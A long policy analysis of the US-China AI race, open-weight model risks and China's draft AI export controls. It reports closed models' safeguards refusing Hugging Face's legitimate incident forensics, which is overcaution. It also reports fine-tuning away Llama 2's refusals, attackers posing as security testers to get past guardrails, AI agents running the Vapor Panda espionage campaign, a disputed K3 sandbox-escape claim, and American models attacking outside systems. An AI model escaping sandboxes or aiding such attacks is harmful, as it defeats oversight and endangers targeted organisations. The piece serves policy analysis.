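| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams, their enmity and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other's capabilities. If all the capabilities are known, the most capable team always wins, but it has to move fast enough to discourage the second. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.75, while a lead of 0.2 gives only 0.25, which means a 75% risk of disaster.

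There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if the teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites the second exception when he doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. But that exception concerns the number of teams, and a bigger lead does make the leader more careful when the teams know one another's capabilities.

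The model may also be too optimistic in leaving out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they couldn't bear to fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

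### What published weights reveal

Published weights give the two sides unequal knowledge. American labs can closely examine the models that trailing Chinese labs release, but Chinese labs can't see the models that American labs keep in house.

Whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on what the leader learns. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, and more dangerously when they discover they are close. Kimi K3 could have had either effect, because its coding scores made the gap look small and the later hacking tests made it look large. In this case, better information should have reduced the pressure to race.

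Information also matters for trust, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In an assurance game, each side has to know whether the other is pacing its development. Published weights help only a little, because they show the models a lab has finished but not the ones it is training now.

### A third player

The race may also include a third developer that trails both leaders, gains little from restraint and publishes its models, such as a lab in another country or a Chinese startup that Beijing doesn't control. This developer gets no share of what the leaders gain by slowing down. If they do slow down, its own model may become the best one available, so its reasons to continue are strongest when the leaders' pact is working.

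Suppose that q is 0.5 and that, during mutual pacing, the third player has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by publishing something dangerous. Mutual pacing is then worth 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, to each leader. Suppose also that a leader who races finishes before the third player can do any harm, so it still gets 5. Because 5 is more than 4.8, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and q would have to exceed 0.52 to make the pact stable.

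This result depends on the assumption that racing protects the leader from the third player. If the third player is equally dangerous whatever the leaders do, racing alone is worth only 0.8 × 5, or 4. The pact is worth less than before, but at 4.8 it is still worth more than racing alone, so neither leader has a reason to break it. Opponents of pacing therefore have to show both that someone will publish dangerous models anyway and that racing would reduce the danger, for example by producing better defences in time.

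The third player also matters less if it depends on the leaders. A lab that learns mostly from American models would slow down during a pause, like the follower in the earlier illustration. If the slowdown cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 5%, mutual pacing would be worth 5.7 and the pact would be stable again.

The third player does not undermine the pact if one of the parties can restrain it. If Beijing can stop a Chinese startup from publishing, the startup's behaviour is part of China's side of the bargain, and the Americans need assurance only about Beijing. The leaders may have a shared reason to use such powers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating risks from misuse and proliferation could lead rivals to cooperate on preventing the spread of AI.

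The leaders could also offer a laggard something in return for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can have an interest in keeping this bargain even without outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. A long pause could remove that restraint by letting the laggard catch up.

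All of this is harder with many third parties. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome. If each of six labs has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will publish it. Once the first model is online, a second lab's mistake adds less harm, but the other labs can't undo the first mistake by being cautious.

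### Are they racing for the same prize?

Some analysts reject the idea of a single race. They think China cares more about spreading AI through its economy and selling it abroad than about building the first superhuman system. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among their model's omissions. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

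If they are right, China has less to gain by winning. Suppose that being the sole winner is worth 7 to China and still 10 to the United States, and that both think q is 0.2. China would get 5.6 by racing alone, so it would keep to a mutual slowdown worth 6. The United States would get 8 by racing alone, so it would race. China would then race too, because it would get 3.6 by racing and 1.6 by holding back. The American belief in a race would have caused the race, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

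Ding doubts that being first is worth so much to either country. His research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, found that they took decades to change economies and armies. He also thinks China is worse than the United States at adopting new technology. China has big cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If being first were worth only 7 to each country, mutual pacing would be stable once q exceeded about 0.14.

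But AI may not spread like electricity. One of Ding's readers objected that he hardly considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If that happens quickly, a small lead could become decisive before either country had finished adopting the previous generation. Ding does mention this, but he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. He expects whole economies and armies to adapt much more slowly. That is a good argument about adoption, but a lab that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

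There is also some evidence that Chinese companies, like American ones, want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it in 2025, which the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited as a reason not to pause. A company's ambitions aren't a national plan, but Chinese labs could reach a dangerous capability without one, just by trying to sell better coding agents.

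China's aims would still affect what it could accept in a deal. If China mainly wants its models used everywhere, it would give up fairly little by agreeing not to train anything beyond the present frontier. It would lose much more from a limit on publishing weights, because its labs win users abroad through open releases.

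## What changes when a rival publishes its weights?

Chinese labs would lose many of their users if publishing weights were limited, so a limit needs a good reason. The main one is that publication is permanent. Once a model's weights are online, anyone can use its capabilities, and a pact among closed labs can't undo that or stop a rival from publishing a better model. An agreement to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals therefore has to cover publication and take effect before the weights go online.

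### What the developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or stop others from removing the model's safeguards. A lab trains a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Removing the refusals costs far less than the original training because the model already has the knowledge it needs to answer. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with one graphics chip and less than $200. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests, and it kept its general abilities. Newer models have the same weakness if their safeguards consist mainly of trained refusals.

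Companies that sell closed models usually add separate programs that check requests and answers, but people who run their own copy of an open model can leave these out. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open model, didn't prevent it from attempting offensive hacking in their tests. The institutes had to switch off the safeguards on the American models to measure what those models could do. K3 is much worse at hacking than the American models, but an attacker can use all of its ability without having to get around safeguards, as they would with an American model.

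Moonshot also can't watch for misuse of K3 on other people's machines. A hosting company could monitor its own customers for misuse, though a customer who objected could move to another host.

The remaining barrier is hardware. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people therefore can't run the model on their own computers, but a government or a well-funded gang could, and others can rent the machines. Smaller models need much less memory. In a comment on Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion, one reader claimed that GLM-5.2 could do useful security work on four small desktop AI computers.

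### A minimum that only rises

The most capable open-weight model sets a minimum level of capability available to everyone who can pay for the hardware. This minimum can rise but not fall, because people would still have the models they had already downloaded even if every lab stopped publishing.

A pact among closed labs can slow the rise of the minimum. In the earlier illustration, a follower that learned partly from the leader was five months behind and needed eight months to catch up once the leader stopped. If the follower publishes its models, everyone gets the leader's present capability after eight months instead of five, so the pact delays this by three months. If the follower makes all its progress independently, the pact causes no delay, at least until the follower catches up.

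The minimum also limits how long one company can keep a capability from the public. A rough forecast by scaling01 has Moonshot and Z.ai matching the general capability of Claude Mythos Preview around the end of December. If either publishes such a model, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview will have delayed general access to that level of capability by about nine months. The delay may well be longer for hacking, because K3 was further behind in hacking than in coding.

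Nine months can still be useful if defenders get the model first. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Z.ai similarly warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems in August, before publishing GLM-5.3. Once an organisation has fixed a weakness, attackers can't exploit it even with a better model. If the fixes come quickly enough, the harm these models can do may fall even though the capability available to everyone only rises.

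### What attackers have done with Chinese models

The largest well-documented case involves a hacking group that the American security company CrowdStrike links to China and calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 October 2026 in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Scale a Global Espionage Campaign*. ARTEX is a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. A person chose the targets and gave instructions at important points, and the agents decided which commands to run. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

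Over 11 days starting on 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had broken into nine organisations and kept working inside them. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike gave another outlet a figure of about 140 compromised targets, but this includes cases where it had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded.

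The agents used familiar techniques, but faster and on more targets at once. A CrowdStrike executive said a human hacker typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He also said organisations could still detect and stop such attacks if they watched their systems closely.

It's less clear how much the open weights mattered. The group may have used DeepSeek's own online service, in which case DeepSeek could have noticed and closed the accounts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may instead have run models on its own machines to save money, since a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. ARTEX's documentation suggests the framework can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked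 group*.

In November the FBI warned that many kinds of attackers were using ARTEX, and that Chinese models were the most common choice in the installations investigators had examined. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the bureau attributed the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models to their capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when attackers presented their work as a security test. A closed model could have all three qualities, but attackers could keep using the published DeepSeek versions even if the company improved its safeguards now.

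Closed models don't keep attackers out entirely. Amazon found attackers stealing the keys to people's accounts with AI services and using those accounts to hunt for more keys. But a provider can cut off this access by canceling the stolen keys, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

ARTEX shows how little it helps to withdraw something after publication. Its developer took the code down on 8 October because people were abusing it. Vapor Panda began using it nine days later, and copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. ARTEX is ordinary software, but model weights are just as easy to copy.

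A smaller hacking operation earlier in the year was much less successful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes one man in Zhuhai who connected a DeepSeek model to a free agent program. The agent searched for promising software flaws and tried to exploit three of them on its own but failed each time. The man had more success by hand and stole some data, though he didn't take over any target completely. Vapor Panda was already a skilled group, so the difference in results may be due more to the operators than to the models. Neither case shows that an open model can turn a beginner into a serious threat, although the FBI believes ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex attacks.

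Press reports also cite an August incident as evidence that K3 is dangerous. Frontier Security, an American research company, said that K3 had broken out of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox. The company ran this test independently, using the institute's free sandbox software, and the institute blamed the way the company had configured the software (Insurance Journal, 2026). The institute also said that the company had offered no evidence for its claims.

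Frontier Security's claim is weak evidence that K3 is unusually hard to control, because K3 did not try to attack anyone else's systems, whereas American models had done so in several incidents that summer. But the developer of a closed model could suspend it if a similar fault turned up. Moonshot no longer had that option because it had published K3's weights ten days before Frontier Security made its claim.

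### The case for openness

Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the July intrusion into its systems, the best-known AI accident of the year. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried closed American models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the logs never left its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours when it would usually take days.

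Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to prepare for emergencies by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. American companies could reduce the need for this by approving trusted defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But an approval scheme will always leave out some small organisations, all of which can use an open model without asking permission.

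Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made the wider case for openness on 24 July. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed it that day. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, though they mostly sell closed models. The letter later had more than 270 signatories.

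*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the main arguments of an open letter. According to the letter, closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, while an open model lets many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter also argues that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few companies control an important technology. It describes distillation as a normal, widely used technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

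The events of 2026 support parts of this argument. A business that runs its own copy of a model can't lose it overnight, the way Fable 5's customers did in June. And outsiders learned about the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic largely because the victims or the companies disclosed them. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers that can run them.

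The letter's weakest point is its suggestion that openness generally makes AI safer. Researchers who find a weakness in an open model can tell its developer, but the developer can't fix the copies others have. CyberScoop reports that security experts expect low-level criminals to be among the main beneficiaries, because they have lacked the skill or money for serious attacks.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the field. A software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines within days. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. If he is right, the same open model could improve computer security while also being disastrous for public health.

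### Would a ban on Chinese models help?

The letter was partly a response to talk of a ban. After Moonshot announced K3, the Trump administration considered ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including security warnings and limits on government purchases. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List the year before. Listing a lab would not necessarily stop Americans from using its models. Hugging Face, an American company, ran GLM-5.2 in July 2026, when the model's developer, Zhipu, was already on the list.

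Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety as an excuse to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

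He argues against a ban on business use because it wouldn't address either of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, whether or not American businesses use published ones. The second is that criminals or terrorists will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Open models may make this more likely, but the attackers are unlikely to be American businesses that would obey a ban.

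This argument is convincing about misuse. A US ban would not remove the models from hackers' computers, and it would deprive defenders of tools like the one Hugging Face used. A ban could still serve other purposes, such as keeping American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers. It might also reduce the Chinese labs' income and influence, although they already earn little from free downloads.

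Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, instead of a ban. He also wants his usual measures on chips and distillation. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible at least for biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt China too.

The same tests would affect open and closed models differently. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its developer can block harmful requests and suspend suspicious accounts. An open model with the same knowledge should fail if people can easily remove its safeguards. Above some level of capability, mandatory testing could therefore keep most open models off the market without formally banning them. This would benefit Anthropic commercially, as its critics suspect, but the difference in risk is still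 real.

By early December, Washington had not broadly restricted Chinese open-weight models or punished their makers for distillation. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI Use* reports that officials have most recently discussed a much milder step, requiring American companies to say on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for instance, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hope this would discourage companies from using Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing, but it isn't clear how much support the plan has. The government would learn more about who uses these models, but a disclosure rule would be no better than a ban at stopping attackers.

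### What an agreement would have to cover

An agreement that only limits training at the frontier lets labs behind the frontier publish the weights of any model up to that limit. If frontier models already have dangerous capabilities, as they seem to in hacking, those capabilities will become available to everyone as soon as a lab that publishes its weights catches up. The parties would need a separate, lower limit for publication.

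Limiting publication alone is not enough either, because a lab that trains a dangerous model and keeps it private may still lose the weights to a thief or a disgruntled employee, who could put them online. Training limits reduce the number of models that could leak this way.

Any test of a model has to come before its weights are published, and someone must have the authority to delay the release if the model fails. A forbidden training run may last for months, so an inspector who discovers it halfway through can still demand that it stop, but a forbidden publication is complete within hours. Fines or sanctions might deter later releases, but they can't undo one that has already happened.

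K3 shows how outside testing before a release could have worked. The British and American institutes released their first assessment of the model on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. But only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have delayed the release, whatever the institutes had found. The institutes could also run only some of their hacking evaluations because of how K3 was hosted.

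In August, the White House showed companies a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. It covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, initially leaving out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. The government may add open models later if they make a breakthrough. Until then, American negotiators would find it awkward to ask Beijing to test Chinese open models before publication.

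Tests of an open model also have to consider what other people could modify it to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested this in 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold, and it added little to what other open models could already do.

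Comparing a new model with existing open models is useful for an agreement, because a model that is no more capable than they are in any dangerous subject adds little risk. Hundreds of small models would pass easily, and only the few labs with the most capable models would need permission to publish. But a lab can't predict all the tools that others will later build around its model. Programs like ARTEX make existing models more useful to attackers, so the limit should leave some margin for them.

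### Safeguards that survive modification

The limits on publication could be looser if developers could make safeguards that are hard to remove. The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen. Filtering the data didn't harm the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

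The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a larger model may be better at working out what the developer left out.

Other researchers try to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that can be removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia so that most of its biology knowledge ended up in one group of weights, then deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an earlier method that removes knowledge from a model after training. Amodei also describes modular training research by Anthropic and AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer, but he gives no results.

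Knowledge of hacking is harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology. A model that writes good software has to understand how software fails, and a model that repairs security flaws has to find them first. A lab could publish an excellent general assistant that knows little about biological viruses, but it would struggle to remove hacking knowledge without making the model a worse programmer.

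Chinese labs have begun to reduce their models' hacking abilities before releasing them. Tencent did this with Hy4, which it released in November, and Moonshot did it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on offensive hacking from the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk. A low hacking score at release also isn't enough, because someone who has the weights can later train the model on hacking.

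A safeguard is good enough for an agreement if removing it is more expensive than the alternatives, such as using an older open model that never had the safeguard. Before a lab publishes a model's weights, testers could measure this by giving a skilled team a fixed budget to restore the ability the safeguard is meant to block. On present evidence, some models might pass such a test in biology, but a strong coding model probably wouldn't pass one in hacking.

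## Can Beijing restrain its labs, and does it want to?

Beijing can almost certainly stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model, and in October 2026 it proposed a licensing system that would make this easier. It has shown much less interest in slowing AI development. Its rules cover what companies offer to the Chinese public and what they send abroad, but don't limit how capable the models that labs train can be.

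### Powers already in force

Since August 2023, companies have had to register most chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. Companies first test the service themselves, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Under the technical standard for these tests, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The standard mostly concerns the text a model produces, including political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking.

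These rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a lab can train any model it wants in private. They also do little to restrict releases meant only for foreign users.

The Data Security Law of 2021 gives officials another way to intervene. It defines "important data" and a more sensitive category, "core data", which bears on national security or the foundations of the economy. If a company breaks the rules on core data, regulators can fine it up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and close its business. If a lab trains on such data, the government has a legal reason to inspect its work.

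Beijing can also review foreign investments, and it has used this power against an AI company that had already left the country. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk (2026), China's commerce ministry examined the deal, and the country's economic planning agency then led a security review that ended in the deal's reversal. Other founders will have noticed that Beijing could still undo the sale after Manus had moved.

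Much of Beijing's power over companies doesn't depend on AI-specific rules. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The following summer, they ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's biggest ride-hailing app, within days of its New York listing. Both companies were far larger than Moonshot or Z.ai is now. Officials can also give instructions in private, and they met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026. Open releases continued after those meetings, with Z.ai publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

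Webster has no doubt that the government could stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This seems right for K3 at least, because officials had 11 days to object between Moonshot's announcement and the release of the weights.

### What Announcement 48 would control

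On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue, which dates from 2001, has mostly covered fields where the rest of the world depends on China, such as processing rare earths and making battery materials.

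The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministries would ban six of the AI entries from export and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table lists the entries that matter most for the labs, based on that analysis and *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin.

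| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| High-performance agents for use in those same sensitive settings | Ban |
| Models trained on core data and offered as a service | Ban |
| Models trained on important data and offered as a service | Licence, with exceptions |
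| Core technology of the largest or most capable models | Licence |
| AI that helps find security flaws, above certain thresholds | Licence |
| Designs for some AI and memory chips | Licence |

The entry on the core technology of large models is the most important one for open weights. It covers the weights themselves, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it well or running it quickly. A lab would need a licence to export any of these if the model met one of three conditions:

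- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it is at a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten

The first threshold would not yet apply to any Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the Chinese models with the most training compute had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 20 October, a fifth of the limit. The limit comes from US policy. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and California uses it in SB 53.

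The second threshold covers more models because of how Chinese labs build them. Labs with little compute favour mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a small part of the network for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its full name indicates, uses only about 95 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. This model would therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after about 175 trillion tokens, far more than labs usually train on. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would reach it after 7 trillion.

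Four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters by 20 October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had none that large, but each had a model near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times. A lab could avoid this threshold by keeping its models just under 2 trillion parameters, but might still meet the third condition.

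That third condition is very loose. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, its training efficiency or its worldwide use. The ministries would look to "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but the draft doesn't name any, and these sources often disagree. Kimi K3 was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index in July and September. GLM-5.2 has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but in early July it was more popular than Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, so it might have qualified on usage. A place in the top ten also depends on what other companies release, so a model could qualify one month and not the next.

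Accounts differ on how the conditions combine. The Straits Times says the licence requirement applies to models that are trained on important data and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten place. That would exempt a huge model trained only on ordinary data. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats data and size as separate grounds for control, and *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, also presents size as sufficient by itself. The law firm's reading is more detailed and probably correct.

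The data entries could affect smaller models too. A model trained on important data would be exempt from the licence requirement if the data were lawfully public, or if they made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the lab met other conditions, including that the model doesn't reproduce them. These entries apply when a lab exports the weights, even if the training data stay in China.

### What labs could still do freely

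China's Ministry of Commerce considers a technology exported when a company transfers it from inside China to somewhere outside. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model in Beijing receives answers but not the model. A ministry spokesperson used this distinction to classify the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad, according to a Xinhua report by 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The table shows what would happen to a model that needed a licence.

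| What the lab does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device | Not an export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud computers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence |
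| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

An automatic licence should let a lab export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. An ordinary one can take about nine weeks, which is longer than some labs go between model releases. China's regulations on technology exports give officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to check the contract.

Suppose Moonshot builds a 3-trillion-parameter model and a bank in Singapore wants a private copy. Under these rules, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to supply it. But if Moonshot published the weights for everyone, it would get an automatic licence and the bank could download them. This makes little sense as a defence against misuse, because publishing the weights also makes them available to every criminal who can pay for the hardware.

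It makes more sense if the ministries mainly want to protect technology that companies have chosen to keep private. ChinaTalk sorts the AI entries into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and places the frontier-model entry mostly in the first group. It also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so officials may not separate the two aims.

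The export bans could restrict open models more than the licences do. Automatic licences apply to technologies that need a licence, so they wouldn't help a lab whose model fell under a ban. The ban on AI for malicious code seems aimed at specialised attack tools, but a general model that is good enough at coding can also write malicious code, and the line between the two isn't clear. If officials decided that a strong coding model met the ban's technical thresholds, the lab could not lawfully publish it.

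The proposal would exempt models whose weights are already online, including Kimi K3. ChinaTalk points out that this gives labs a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The proposal could therefore speed up releases in the short term.

### A duty to register first

One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Since 16 October, any company that wants to export one of the 40 technologies has had to register the export with MOFCOM beforehand. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that a company had started but not completed, and companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The ministry's full answers, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces, give three specific triggers:

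- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller outside China

MOFCOM can add other cases. The third trigger would have applied to the Manus sale. Posting weights on a website doesn't obviously fit any of the triggers, but the registration form includes a question about exports that happen without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Akin still described the scope of the duty as unsettled on 20 November.

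DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently decided not to take the risk. The state-affiliated account that announced their registration said both had then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. DeepSeek had no model above either numerical threshold at the time. It may have counted itself in the world's top ten, fallen under another entry or registered as a precaution.

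Registration requires a company to inform the ministry, but not to wait for a licence. Officials learn about a release before it happens, when they can still ask the company to delay it. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, and thinks the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

### Is the rule final?

No final version appears to have come out by 4 December. Comments closed on 15 November, and two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still referred to "proposed revisions". So did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which a legal website posted on 3 December, although the firm may have written it before comments closed.

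Earlier revisions took much longer than three weeks. The ministries published one draft on 2 January 2025 (Zhong, 2025, *Nation plans tech export rule changes*), and the final announcement followed on 15 July (*关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告*, 2025). That revision changed only five entries. A bigger one took nearly a year, from the end of 2022 to 21 December 2023. At those speeds, the AI rules would become final between late April and October 2027. The ministries may move faster this time, since they considered the matter urgent enough to require registration immediately.

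The ministries may also soften the draft. *因时而变*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), explains that they narrowed or clarified several new entries in the 2023 revision after hearing from industry. That revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. This time, MOFCOM says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, which may be why the draft treats open releases so generously. MOFCOM also promises to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. A threshold of 2 trillion parameters could look low within a year or two if Alibaba carries out its plans.

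### How the labs have changed their releases

Some Chinese labs became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had released the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights, so users can't download the full version. Tencent and Moonshot made their newest models less able to carry out cyberattacks, while models from all three companies improved at defence. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' hacking abilities, and soon their abilities in biology, would become strong enough to do real harm.

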